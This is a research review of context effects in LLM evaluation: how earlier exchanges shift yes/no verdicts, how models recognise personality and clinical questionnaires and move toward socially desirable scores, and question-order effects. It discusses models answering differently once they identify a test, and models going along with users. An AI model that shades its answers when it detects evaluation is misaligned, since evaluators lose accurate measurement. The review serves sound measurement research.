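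A model that gives the same answer in every fresh context can still change it after earlier exchanges. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five borderline forum comments in all ten fresh runs. After ten exchanges with mostly "no" answers, it accepted all five in all ten runs.

### Which way the answers moved

Those five comments moved toward "yes" after a history of "no". The average score was −0.113 after mostly-"no" histories and −0.101 after even splits. In both cases the score measures the change in "no", so a negative score means "no" became less common. Temkit's main text describes the overall result the opposite way, as a shift toward "no" after every kind of history.

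The appendix uses the formula to give each of the five comments a score of −1, because "no" fell from ten out of ten runs to none. It explains that the model moved away from the verdicts in the history.

A separate measurement of token probabilities confirms that the shift is toward "yes". On the 21 code items in a fresh context, the average probability that the first word of the answer was "Yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2. Histories of 5 and 50 exchanges raised this probability in both models, whether the history was mostly "no" or mostly "yes". After even-split histories, the scores on these items were −0.30 for Nano and −0.45 for Llama, and their size also supports a shift toward "yes". If Nano's probability of "no" started at about 0.87, a change of 0.30 could only have been a fall.

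Since Temkit left out unreadable answers, every "no" that disappeared became a "yes", and the results can be restated in those terms. The last column applies to borderline items and comes from the coefficients of Temkit's regression:

| History | Published score | Change in "yes", all items | Change in "yes", borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | +20.7 points |
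| Even split | −0.101 | +10.1 points | +16.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +3.9 points |

All three kinds of history made "yes" more common, by 8.9 points on average. The published average of −0.054 is smaller because it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes", which partly cancel. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed. On Temkit's reading, we would learn little from this, since an item that already gets "no" nearly every time can't move further toward "no". On the corrected reading, these verdicts had plenty of room to change but hardly did.

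Several of the study's other conclusions change too. Temkit found that "negative" histories had about 1.5 times as much effect as "positive" ones on the same items. That ratio still holds for the size of the change, but the change was toward "yes". Temkit also calls Qwen3 4B "contrarian" because its average score was positive. By the formula, a positive score means going along with the history, so Qwen3 4B may be one of the few models that conformed. An average over three kinds of history can't show whether any single model conformed, nor can it support the claim that larger models resist the effect better.

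Temkit also found that models followed the history when it agreed with an item's correct answer and resisted it otherwise. A general rise in "yes" answers would produce both results. Temkit coded the borderline items as "yes", so "yes" was the expected answer for two-thirds of the items. More "yes" answers to these items look like assimilation after a mostly-"yes" history and like contrast after a mostly-"no" history.

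chutapp's *AMEL*, the public repository for the study, still summarises an earlier version with eleven models as "Assimilation, not contrast". It also contains the individual answers, so anyone can recount them as "yes" and "no" without using the bias score.

### Why even a balanced history had an effect

An even split of "yes" and "no" verdicts had nearly as much effect as a mostly-"no" history, which suggests that most of the change came from a run of similar trials, whatever their verdicts. The balance of verdicts added a smaller contrast effect: the models answered "yes" less often after mostly-"yes" histories than after mostly-"no" ones. If the models had copied the verdicts they saw, "yes" would have become more common after mostly-"yes" histories and less common after mostly-"no" ones, and an even split would have had little effect.

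This also changes how to read Temkit's position test. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 judged code after 50 exchanges, 45 with evenly split verdicts and five with "no" verdicts. The rate of "yes" verdicts rose by 36 points when the five came at the start, 39 when they came at the end and 38 when they were spread throughout, with no detectable difference between positions. But histories of 50 evenly split exchanges also raised the rate, by 30 points in Nano and 45 in Llama, or about 38 on average. The five "no" exchanges therefore added nothing that the test could detect, and moving them could hardly have made a difference. This undercuts Temkit's conclusion that five biased exchanges are enough to produce the whole effect, wherever they are.

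A control with factual questions gives better evidence about the cause. Temkit replaced the 50 code judgments with 50 exchanges such as a question about the capital of France and the answer "Paris". The change in "yes" on the code items was much smaller:

| History of 50 exchanges | GPT-4.1 Nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Code judgments with evenly split verdicts | +30 points | +45 points |
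| Factual questions | +5 points | +18 points |

The 5 points for Nano could be due to chance. In both models, a long conversation alone explains less than half of the effect, and the rest depends on the earlier trials resembling the current one. The factual exchanges differed from the code judgments in subject and answer format, and they involved no evaluation, so the control can't show which kind of resemblance matters.

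One possibility is that the models learned from the histories what code the evaluator considers acceptable, much as a rater might learn to use a scale from earlier ratings. In fresh contexts, Nano and Llama seldom approved any code, although a third of the test items were clearly good. But examples of approved code can't be the whole explanation, because a history of just five exchanges, nearly all of them rejections, still raised "yes" by 32 points. Perhaps seeing some truly bad code was enough to make the next item look acceptable.

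The models may also have become more likely to say "yes" without becoming more approving. "Yes" meant approval in all three areas, so the main results can't separate the two effects. Temkit asked two models the reverse question, whether the code should be rejected, but reports only the relative sizes of the changes, not their direction. The distinction would matter a lot in an opinion survey, because a model that becomes more likely to say "yes" will agree more with both a statement and its opposite. An evaluator who asks about only one of them could mistake this for a change of view.

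Some of the change may come from differences in which answers could be classified. Temkit's program could not classify 9.7% of answers in fresh contexts, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% after a history. Many of these answers were conditional ("This depends on..."), and a history of plain verdicts would make such answers less common. The published effect is −0.17 standard deviations, and Temkit calculated that it could range from −0.03 to −0.32 under the most extreme assumptions about the unclassified answers. These answers could therefore account for most of the average effect, but only if nearly all of them leaned in the direction that shrinks it. They could not produce the very large changes in code review by Nano and Llama, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B gave most of the unclassified answers.

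### Verdicts and cases can have opposite effects

In Temkit's histories, bad items always came with "no" and good items with "yes". The bad items in a mostly-"no" history could therefore have made the next item look better by comparison, while the "no" verdicts pulled the model toward another "no". Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied cases and verdicts separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* and found both effects.

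The models were shown three past cases and decided requests for refunds, repairs and similar claims under written policies. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a computer game after playing it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and sends other requests to discretionary review. The three past cases were copies of this request with a few details changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in all six runs when the past cases were marked APPROVE, and in none of six when the same cases were marked DENY.

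The main experiment used 65 requests on which DeepSeek had wavered when it saw no past cases. It approved 55.1% of them without past cases and the following percentages with them:

| Decision shown on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the decisions on past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised approval of the next case by 41.7 points on average, which is assimilation. When the decisions were absent, past cases that deserved approval lowered approval of the next case by 26.2 points compared with past cases that deserved denial, which is contrast. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, at 32.7 and 21.0 points.

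This kind of contrast is not necessarily a mistake. A request from a customer who played for three hours more obviously breaks the rule when it appears next to requests from three customers who played for less than two. To check whether the models were correcting themselves in this way, Yao and colleagues had three people decide 40 of the requests. The contrast was about as large for requests that people would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so it was not simply moving the models toward the right answer. However, the interval around the difference between these figures is wide, from about −25 to +24 points.

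The balance between assimilation and contrast depended on how similar the past cases were to the new request. With near-copies, the verdicts had a larger effect than the facts, so correctly decided past cases produced assimilation overall. The approval rate was 44.1% after approved cases and 28.7% after denied ones. When the past cases were instead modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts on DeepSeek shrank to 9.0 points, while the contrast with the facts remained at 22.3 points. If the two effects are additive, as they nearly are for near-copies, correctly decided cases of this kind would produce contrast of about 13 points. Temkit's histories, which also contained different items with correct verdicts, produced contrast too.

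An opinion questionnaire often contains both kinds of item, such as two differently worded questions about a carbon tax followed by one about nuclear power. If the pattern that Yao and colleagues found holds here, the model's first answer on the tax would pull the second toward it, while its answer on nuclear power would depend more on how that policy compares with the earlier ones. This is an extrapolation, since the researchers in these studies didn't ask models for opinions.

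*Judged in Company* (2026) used another method to separate the effect of earlier verdicts from the effect of the texts. Models judged several items in one prompt, on tasks that included grading and assessing harm, and the researchers edited the earlier verdicts before the model judged a later item. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. Shuffling them among the earlier items changed 5% to 19%, and replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged each item alone changed 2% to 12%. The models were therefore responding to the content of the earlier verdicts, not only to their presence.

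### When the model writes the earlier verdicts itself

Histories assembled by a researcher allow clean comparisons, but in an ordinary session the model produces the earlier verdicts itself. Temkit tested this case by having three models judge all 21 items of an area in one conversation. In one order, the clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, which Temkit's main text attributes to each model's growing history of its own rejections.

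The clearly bad items began at position 14, counting from zero. Any competent judge would say "no" more often as the items got worse, even in fresh contexts, as Temkit acknowledges in an appendix. Showing drift would require putting the same item at different positions. The test also gives little support to the recommendation to mix good and bad items. The mixed order removed the trend across positions, as it would for any judge, but the answers in that order differed more from the fresh-context answers (an average score of −0.116, compared with −0.015).

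In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 different random orders. All 30 proposals were in one prompt. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Part of that 6.4-point gap arises because each proposal appears only once per prompt. After the model accepts one, the remaining proposals include one fewer acceptable one. If each verdict depended only on its proposal, and not on earlier verdicts, this would create a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the observed gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so its lower end is just above 3.4.

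A statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal makes a better test. In its simplest form, it is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\theta + \beta Y + \gamma F + u), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the quality of the proposal as this judge sees it, $Y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, and $F$ is 1 only for the first proposal in the prompt. The number $u$ is the judge's overall leniency in that prompt. A negative β means contrast, and Li and Ding found one for all three judges. For Gemini, only the immediately preceding verdict mattered, while Claude's verdicts showed contrast with each of the last three.

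Leniency also varied a lot from one prompt to the next, although the proposals were always the same. It varied most for GPT-5.4-mini (variance 1.17). If this judge accepts a proposal half the time in an average prompt, it would accept it about 75% of the time when its leniency is one standard deviation above average, and about 25% of the time when it is one standard deviation below. As with the rating scales of Marks and Vollberg, verdicts from the same prompt share a standard that can be different in the next prompt.

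Yao and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier verdicts affect its next one in the same conversation. DeepSeek first decided three easy cases, either all deserving approval or all deserving denial, and then a borderline request. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after the approvals than after the denials. The difference is again in the direction of contrast, but the interval runs from −26.8 to +5.4 points, so the experiment does not establish an effect.

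Contrast may arise because models tend to produce sequences of answers that look balanced. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked older models to simulate 20 coin flips. A fair coin switches between heads and tails 3.5 times on average in eight consecutive flips, but most of the models switched about five times, even at high temperatures. They also produced few long runs of the same result. A model with this habit might be more likely to answer "yes" after many "no" answers. But the habit may not carry over to judging proposals, where the task is not to look random, and it depends on layout. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, its rate of switching fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% of a fair coin.

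### Do other behaviours persist through a conversation?

*Old Habits Die Hard* reports what looks like strong assimilation, in behaviours rather than verdicts. It tracked, over many turns of conversation, whether a model gave a false answer, sacrificed accuracy to go along with the user, or declined to answer. Its measure is the probability that a behaviour recurs after a turn in which it occurred, plus the probability that it stays absent after a turn in which it was absent. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference and 2 if the model never changes its behaviour during a conversation.

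The sum averaged 1.31 across three open-weight models. However, the conversations placed similar questions next to each other, which raises the sum even for a model that ignores the conversation history. For example, a model that always declines questions on one topic and always answers those on another would have a sum of 2 if each conversation kept to one topic.

Two further tests in the study help to separate the effect of history from the similarity of the questions. One shuffled the topics. The other, on Llama 3.1 only, compared answers to the same question when the behaviour had or had not occurred in the previous turn:

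| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.12–1.13 | 1.00–1.01 | 1.03 |
| Going along with the user | 1.14–1.33 | 1.06–1.12 | 1.13–1.20 |
| Declining to answer | 1.57–1.59 | 1.04–1.09 | 1.05–1.17 |

Most of the apparent tendency to keep declining disappears in both tests. The researchers conclude from the shuffled conversations that history has more influence when the topic stays the same. That may be right, but models treating similar questions similarly would produce the same drop. When the question is the same, models still show a small tendency to repeat their previous behaviour, most clearly when they went along with the user. Two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had sums between 0.99 and 1.40 with similar questions in a row, but nobody ran the stricter comparison on them.

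The researchers also examined the vector of numbers that each open-weight model computes as it begins an answer. They averaged these vectors separately for answers with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34° to 67° for declining and 6° to 14° for false answers. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, wider angles went with more persistence (a rank correlation of 0.78). The researchers describe the models as geometrically "trapped" by their history.

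The shuffled conversations are evidence against that description. When the topics changed from turn to turn, the angles stayed about the same, but the persistence nearly vanished. A wide angle seems to show that the model represents declining and answering very differently, which would also make it treat similar questions consistently. It does not show that one refusal makes the model more likely to refuse the next question.

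### Does the effect grow with the length of the session?

In the AMEL data, answers after five exchanges differed from fresh answers about as much as answers after 50 did. Temkit's overall correlation between length and score is almost exactly zero, but it combines scores that count "no" with scores that count "yes", so opposite trends could cancel. Within each kind of history, the correlations range from −0.055 to 0.034, so the curve is nearly flat. The largest, for evenly split histories, means that "yes" became very slightly more common in longer histories. Llama 3.2 is a partial exception. On code items, its probability of starting with "Yes" rose by a further 4 points between 5 and 50 exchanges in mostly-"no" histories and by 13 points in mostly-"yes" ones.

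Temkit connects the flat curve to the argument by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) in *Drift No More?* that models drift to a stable level in long conversations and stay there. They measured how far three open-weight models' token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. The models either rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for conflicting changes, or played customers in a simulated service conversation. The distance rose and fell over about ten turns without growing steadily. Restating the goal partway through the service conversations reduced the average distance by 6% to 12%.

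To explain the stability, Dongre and colleagues propose that something pulls the distance $D$ back whenever it gets too large. They fit

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

to successive turns and treat a negative $b$ as evidence of this pull, with an equilibrium at $-a/b$. But $b$ would also be negative if $D$ simply varied by chance around a fixed level, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. If each turn were independent of the last, $b$ would be −1. Four of the six published estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The data therefore support the claim that the distance doesn't keep growing, but they give no evidence of a force that restores it. They also concern style and goals in conversation, so they are at most an analogy for verdicts.

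For yes/no judgments, most of the change may happen within the first five exchanges. Temkit tested no shorter history, so the change could be complete after one exchange or build up over all five.

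## How a run of items reveals which test is being given

Earlier items can change a later answer even if the model's earlier answers have no effect, because together the items show what kind of test the model is taking. "I worry about things" could come from a diary, a letter to an advice column or a conversation with a doctor. Next to "I keep my cool" and "I make friends easily", it almost certainly comes from a personality questionnaire. Models have read about such questionnaires in training, including what the scores mean and which scores people admire. Identifying the test from its items is called *test recognition*, and a model that does this may then give the answers that usually go with that test.

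For a run of items to shift measured stance by revealing which test is being given, the items have to contain enough information to identify the test, and that information has to change the model's answers. The evidence for the first step is much stronger than for the second.

### What the items give away

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that models can tell from a run of items which test they are being given, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They showed models randomly chosen items from a test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and asked where the items came from. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

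Those models are old, and newer ones contain more information about the standard questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four questionnaires about personality, values and morality. Given one item and a list of traits, the models nearly always picked the trait that the item measures (an average F1 score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits gives 0.2). GPT-5 also filled in 79% of the blanked-out key words. When told to aim for a particular score, it missed by only 0.1 points per item on average.

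Much of this requires no memory of the test, since anyone who knows English can connect "talkative" with extraversion. When Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item number, the average reconstruction was no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait would be, though GPT-5 did clearly better. Most of the models therefore seem to understand what the items measure without having memorized the wording. The study asked for this knowledge directly, so it doesn't show that models use it when answering the questions.

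Asking each question in a fresh context hides less than it seems to, because a single item often reveals the trait being measured, though it usually doesn't show whether the question belongs to a formal test.

### How scores change as more items come into view

Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new context for each batch. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores moved toward the end of each trait that people generally find more desirable:

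| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person past about 88% of the population. All eight models moved in the same direction. Going from 1 to 10 items per prompt shifted GPT-4 by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

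When GPT-4 saw a single item and a statement that it was completing a Big Five survey, its scores moved about as far as they did with five items. There were no other items to compare or balance, so naming the test can apparently produce a shift of this size by itself.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 was simply agreeing more as the prompt got longer. They reworded every item so that agreement counted against the trait, which meant that more agreement would have made the model look less open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable. Scores still moved toward the desirable end, but only by 0.54 standard deviations, about half as much as before. Some of the original effect therefore depends on the wording, for reasons the study doesn't establish. Paraphrasing the items and shuffling them made little difference.

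Across models, how often a model recognizes the survey is only weakly related to how much it shifts. GPT-3.5 identified the survey less than half the time but shifted by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku. A model may adjust to the general look of a test without being able to name it, or something besides recognition may contribute to the shift.

Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, a summary of the study for general readers, describes models identifying the survey after answering a handful of questions. That would happen in a running session, but the experiment put each batch of questions into one prompt. Models could well identify the survey in a session too, since the same five items are in context by the fifth trial. A plot of scores against position would then show the model becoming more agreeable and less neurotic over the first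 few trials. This could look like a change of stance or gradual adaptation to the rating scale.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the comparison to four health questionnaires. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1) played a random member of the public and answered the items either one per request or all together, 100 times each way. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the items together produced significantly healthier answers. GPT-4o's drinking score barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models, with published averages for people:

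| Questionnaire | Items alone | Items together | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0–21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0–27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT, 0–40) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (FANTASTIC, 0–100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

These models are from 2024, so they are also out of date.

### A large effect and a small one in the same study

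*When AI Takes the Couch*, in its version of July 2026, has data on more recent models. Its researchers cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, interviewed them, and then gave them clinical questionnaires. They asked the items either one per turn or all in one prompt. Here are the scores for anxiety (GAD-7, from 0 to 21) and worry (PSWQ, from 16 to 80):

| Version | Anxiety, item by item | Anxiety, whole questionnaire | Worry, item by item | Worry, whole questionnaire |
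|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

ChatGPT's worry score fell from 80, the maximum, to 16, the minimum, when it was shown the whole questionnaire at once. The researchers link this to recognition, because ChatGPT and Grok often named the complete questionnaires. But Gemini often named them too, and its scores went up. Claude declined to play the client. The table has only one score per cell, so small differences could be due to chance, but a drop as large as ChatGPT's is hard to explain that way.

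Removing the conversation history had almost no effect in the same study's 200 interview sessions, which compared continuous conversations with ones reset before every question. Five versions of the three products answered eleven open questions, such as "If you had a recurring fear, what would it be?" The researchers counted how often the answers contained any of eleven themes, including shame, fear of replacement and the pressure of evaluation. Continuous and reset sessions differed by 0.13 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.41).

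The first comparison varies whether the model sees the complete test before it gives its first rating. Both formats keep the conversation going, and the outcome is a score with a known healthy end. The second comparison varies whether the model can see its earlier answers, and it involves no questionnaire to identify and no score to improve. The reset also leaves the most important cue in place, because every new conversation opens with the same instructions, including the client role in the therapy sessions. A model that talks about shame because it is playing a therapy client is given that role again after a reset.

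The small effect therefore doesn't rule out that a model recognizes a questionnaire as a test when the items are given in one running session. To check this, the researchers would have needed to give the questionnaire itself with and without a reset before each item, which they did not do.

Comparing only session totals, which were nearly equal, would miss both a change over time and a difference between products. The number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 per question in continuous sessions but fell by 0.037 across the reset conversations, a clear difference in slope (g = 0.61). Among the products, Grok Fast showed more themes when it had its history.

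A further experiment in the study shows that recognizing a test does not determine a model's answers. In 100 sessions, an interviewer asked open questions in one of four styles and then gave the GAD-7 one item at a time. The models named the test correctly afterwards in every session. Their average anxiety score was 13.1 after a warm, supportive interview, 14.0 after one based on cognitive therapy, and 0.04 after a neutral one. It was exactly 0 when the interviewer had invited the model to say that it had no feelings or symptoms.

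The recognition question came after the last item, so it is unclear whether the models identified the test before being asked and, if so, when. Still, the result helps explain why Gemini and ChatGPT moved in opposite directions. A model that identifies a test as a measure of anxiety can infer what a high score means. Whether it then scores high or low can depend on the role it is playing, since a convincing portrayal of a therapy patient includes symptoms.

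### Do more items simply allow a better answer?

A model's answers after a run of items may reflect its stance more accurately than its answers to isolated items, which have served as the baseline so far. A single statement gives a model little to go on, so it may choose something near the middle of the scale, and more items may make clear what the question is about. GPT-4's scores for isolated items did lie near the midpoint, between 2.87 and 3.64.

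There is good evidence that answers to isolated items can be poor measurements. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality test with a fresh context for every item. Some items count toward a trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism), and others count against it ("I keep my cool"). If $F$ is a model's average rating of the first kind and $R$ its average rating of the second, then on a scale from 1 to 5

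$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{response bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of 1. Five of the 56 models gave the same number every time. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Most of the 56 models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models were less biased, so the problem is probably smaller in the models that evaluators care most about, but they still showed some bias even though each item was asked separately.

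O'Malley's results also fit this reading. The models were supposed to imitate a random member of the public, so their answers can be compared with published averages, which O'Malley treats only as a rough guide because they come from particular populations. In all 14 combinations where the answers became significantly healthier, they also moved closer to the average for people. The answers to isolated items described a public with moderate to severe anxiety and depression, which is plainly wrong. O'Malley lists other possible causes of the shift, including the longer prompt and the mixture of positive and negative items, and the design can't separate these from recognition.

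The strongest evidence that GPT-4 recognizes the test is still that naming it had about the same effect as showing five items. This evidence is not decisive, because naming the personality survey also makes each item less ambiguous, which could help the model give a better answer as well as a more flattering one. On a personality survey, the better answer and the more flattering one may even be the same, since companies train chatbots to be agreeable and conscientious.

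*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assign to different replies to real requests for help or advice. Human ratings had linked these replies to particular traits and values, and the study ranked each model's traits and values by these probabilities. The rankings agreed poorly with those from the standard questionnaires. The average correlation was 0.26 for a Big Five questionnaire and 0.31 for one on values, whereas two questionnaires on the same subject correlated at 0.77 and 0.74 respectively. So a model's questionnaire answers may not describe how it behaves, even if they are clear and consistent. But the study didn't vary the number of items in view, so it can't show whether isolated answers would have predicted behaviour any better.

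Recognition probably explains part of the shift in GPT-4, and better information may explain part of the shift in O'Malley's role-play. O'Malley proposes a more decisive experiment, which would keep the items and prompt length the same and change only whether the purpose of the test is apparent. Until someone runs it, an evaluator who finds different scores in the two formats should report both.

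### Making the test harder to game or to recognize

One countermeasure is to remove the obviously better answer, on the assumption that the model will recognize the test. A model that rates "I keep my promises" and "I have a vivid imagination" separately can agree strongly with both, but if it has to say which describes it better, it can't make itself look good on both. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a questionnaire of 30 such pairs. Each pair joined statements about different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as almost equally desirable, with a gap of at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

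Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played 50 characters with known personalities, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression, as instructed. When the models gave ordinary ratings, the second instruction shifted the scores significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When they chose between paired statements, it did so in only 4. The scores from paired statements matched the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

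Okada and colleagues told models to fake their answers and didn't test models that had worked out for themselves which test they were taking. The method is also harder to apply to opinions. An evaluator would have to find policies that are equally desirable, but how desirable the model finds them is often what the evaluator wants to know. A choice between two policies also doesn't by itself show whether the model supports either of them.

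The other approach is to make the items less revealing. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of two questionnaires to remove obvious trait words. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". This goes further than the paraphrases that Salecha and colleagues tried with little success, which kept the meaning of each item. Models could still identify the traits in the rewritten items, but less accurately, with F1 scores falling from 0.85 to 0.68 on the Big Five items and from 0.70 to 0.63 on the items about values.

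To see whether this changed the answers, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in a model's ratings depends on which trait an item measures. For the Big Five, that share fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell from 53% to 43%, with a drop in only five of the eight, and this smaller change could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The drop suggests that models had given similar answers to items on the same trait partly because the trait was easy to spot.

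It could also mean that the new items are worse. The rewritten item on talkativeness asks about carrying on after everyone else has run out of things to say, which is more extreme than being talkative. But the rewritten questionnaires agreed better than the originals with the models' preferences among replies to real requests, which would be surprising if rewriting had only added noise. Neither this study nor the one on paired statements tested whether its method reduces the shift that appears when more items are shown.

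Evaluators who write their own questions avoid the problem of published scoring rules, but models can still recognize the type of test. The models in the 2024 study recognized a personality survey in general, and five new questions about taxes, abortion and immigration would reveal a political survey just as easily.

Hiding the purpose of a test inside a realistic case may not help either. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used short descriptions of people that vary several characteristics at once, a method that makes human respondents less guarded about their prejudices. In one task, German respondents placed Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries at a greater social distance. Some of the eleven models did the reverse and accepted Syrians more readily than Poles or Ukrainians. Weeber and colleagues suggest that any explicit mention of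 a disadvantaged group triggers behaviour the models learned in training, and they found that negative biases persisted in less explicit tasks. If they are right, a single description can trigger this behaviour, and presenting it in a fresh context won't remove the effect.

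## How the order of questions changes the answers

Pollsters were studying the effects of question order long before language models existed. On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half of them heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the share who said yes:

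| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

The usual explanation is that people thought of the two men as alike, so their answer about the first moved their answer about the second closer to it. Order does not have this effect on every pair of questions. When Gallup asked about the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between them was larger when each was asked about second, at about 31 points instead of 21 among people who answered yes or no. *Question order effects*, a survey on political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, found no significant difference between the two orders.

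### Question order, option order and position

Question order is easy to confuse with option order and position. *Option order* is the order in which the possible answers to a single question appear, such as "agree" before "disagree". It can change an answer even when the context contains no other question. *Position* is how far into the session a trial comes, regardless of what the earlier trials were about.

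Moving the Gore question from first to second place changes its position and also puts the Clinton question before it. A two-question session can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the earlier question, because the second question always follows the other one.

The direction of the changes gives a clue to their cause. Clinton gained 7 points when asked about second, while Gore lost 8. If coming second only made people more generous, both men would have gained. In a 1996 Gallup poll on how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people, the share answering "many" or "almost all" rose for both questions when they came second, by about 12 and 10 points. That could be an effect of position, or each question could have made racial hostility seem more common to people answering the next one. An evaluator could test this by asking an unrelated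 question first and checking whether the next answer still changes, as Temkit did with factual questions before code judgments.

### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer noticed something in these polls that order left almost untouched. Here are the pairs of answers in the Clinton–Gore poll, counting only people who said yes or no to both questions:

| Rated honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
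| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **One but not the other** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

The proportion who gave the two men different answers was nearly the same in both orders. This is the *QQ equality* (for "quantum question"). If $M_{AB}$ is the probability that the two answers disagree when question A comes first, and $M_{BA}$ the same probability when B comes first, then

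$$q = M_{AB} - M_{BA} = 0$$

Probability theory doesn't require this, since different people answered in the two orders. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) found strong support for it in national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each.

The equality doesn't measure how far each answer moved. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) measures this with an *order-sensitivity score*, the sum of the absolute changes in the share of "yes" answers to A and to B between first and second place. In the table above, Clinton's share rises by 5.3 points and Gore's falls by 9.5, so the score is 0.148, while $q$ is only −0.003.

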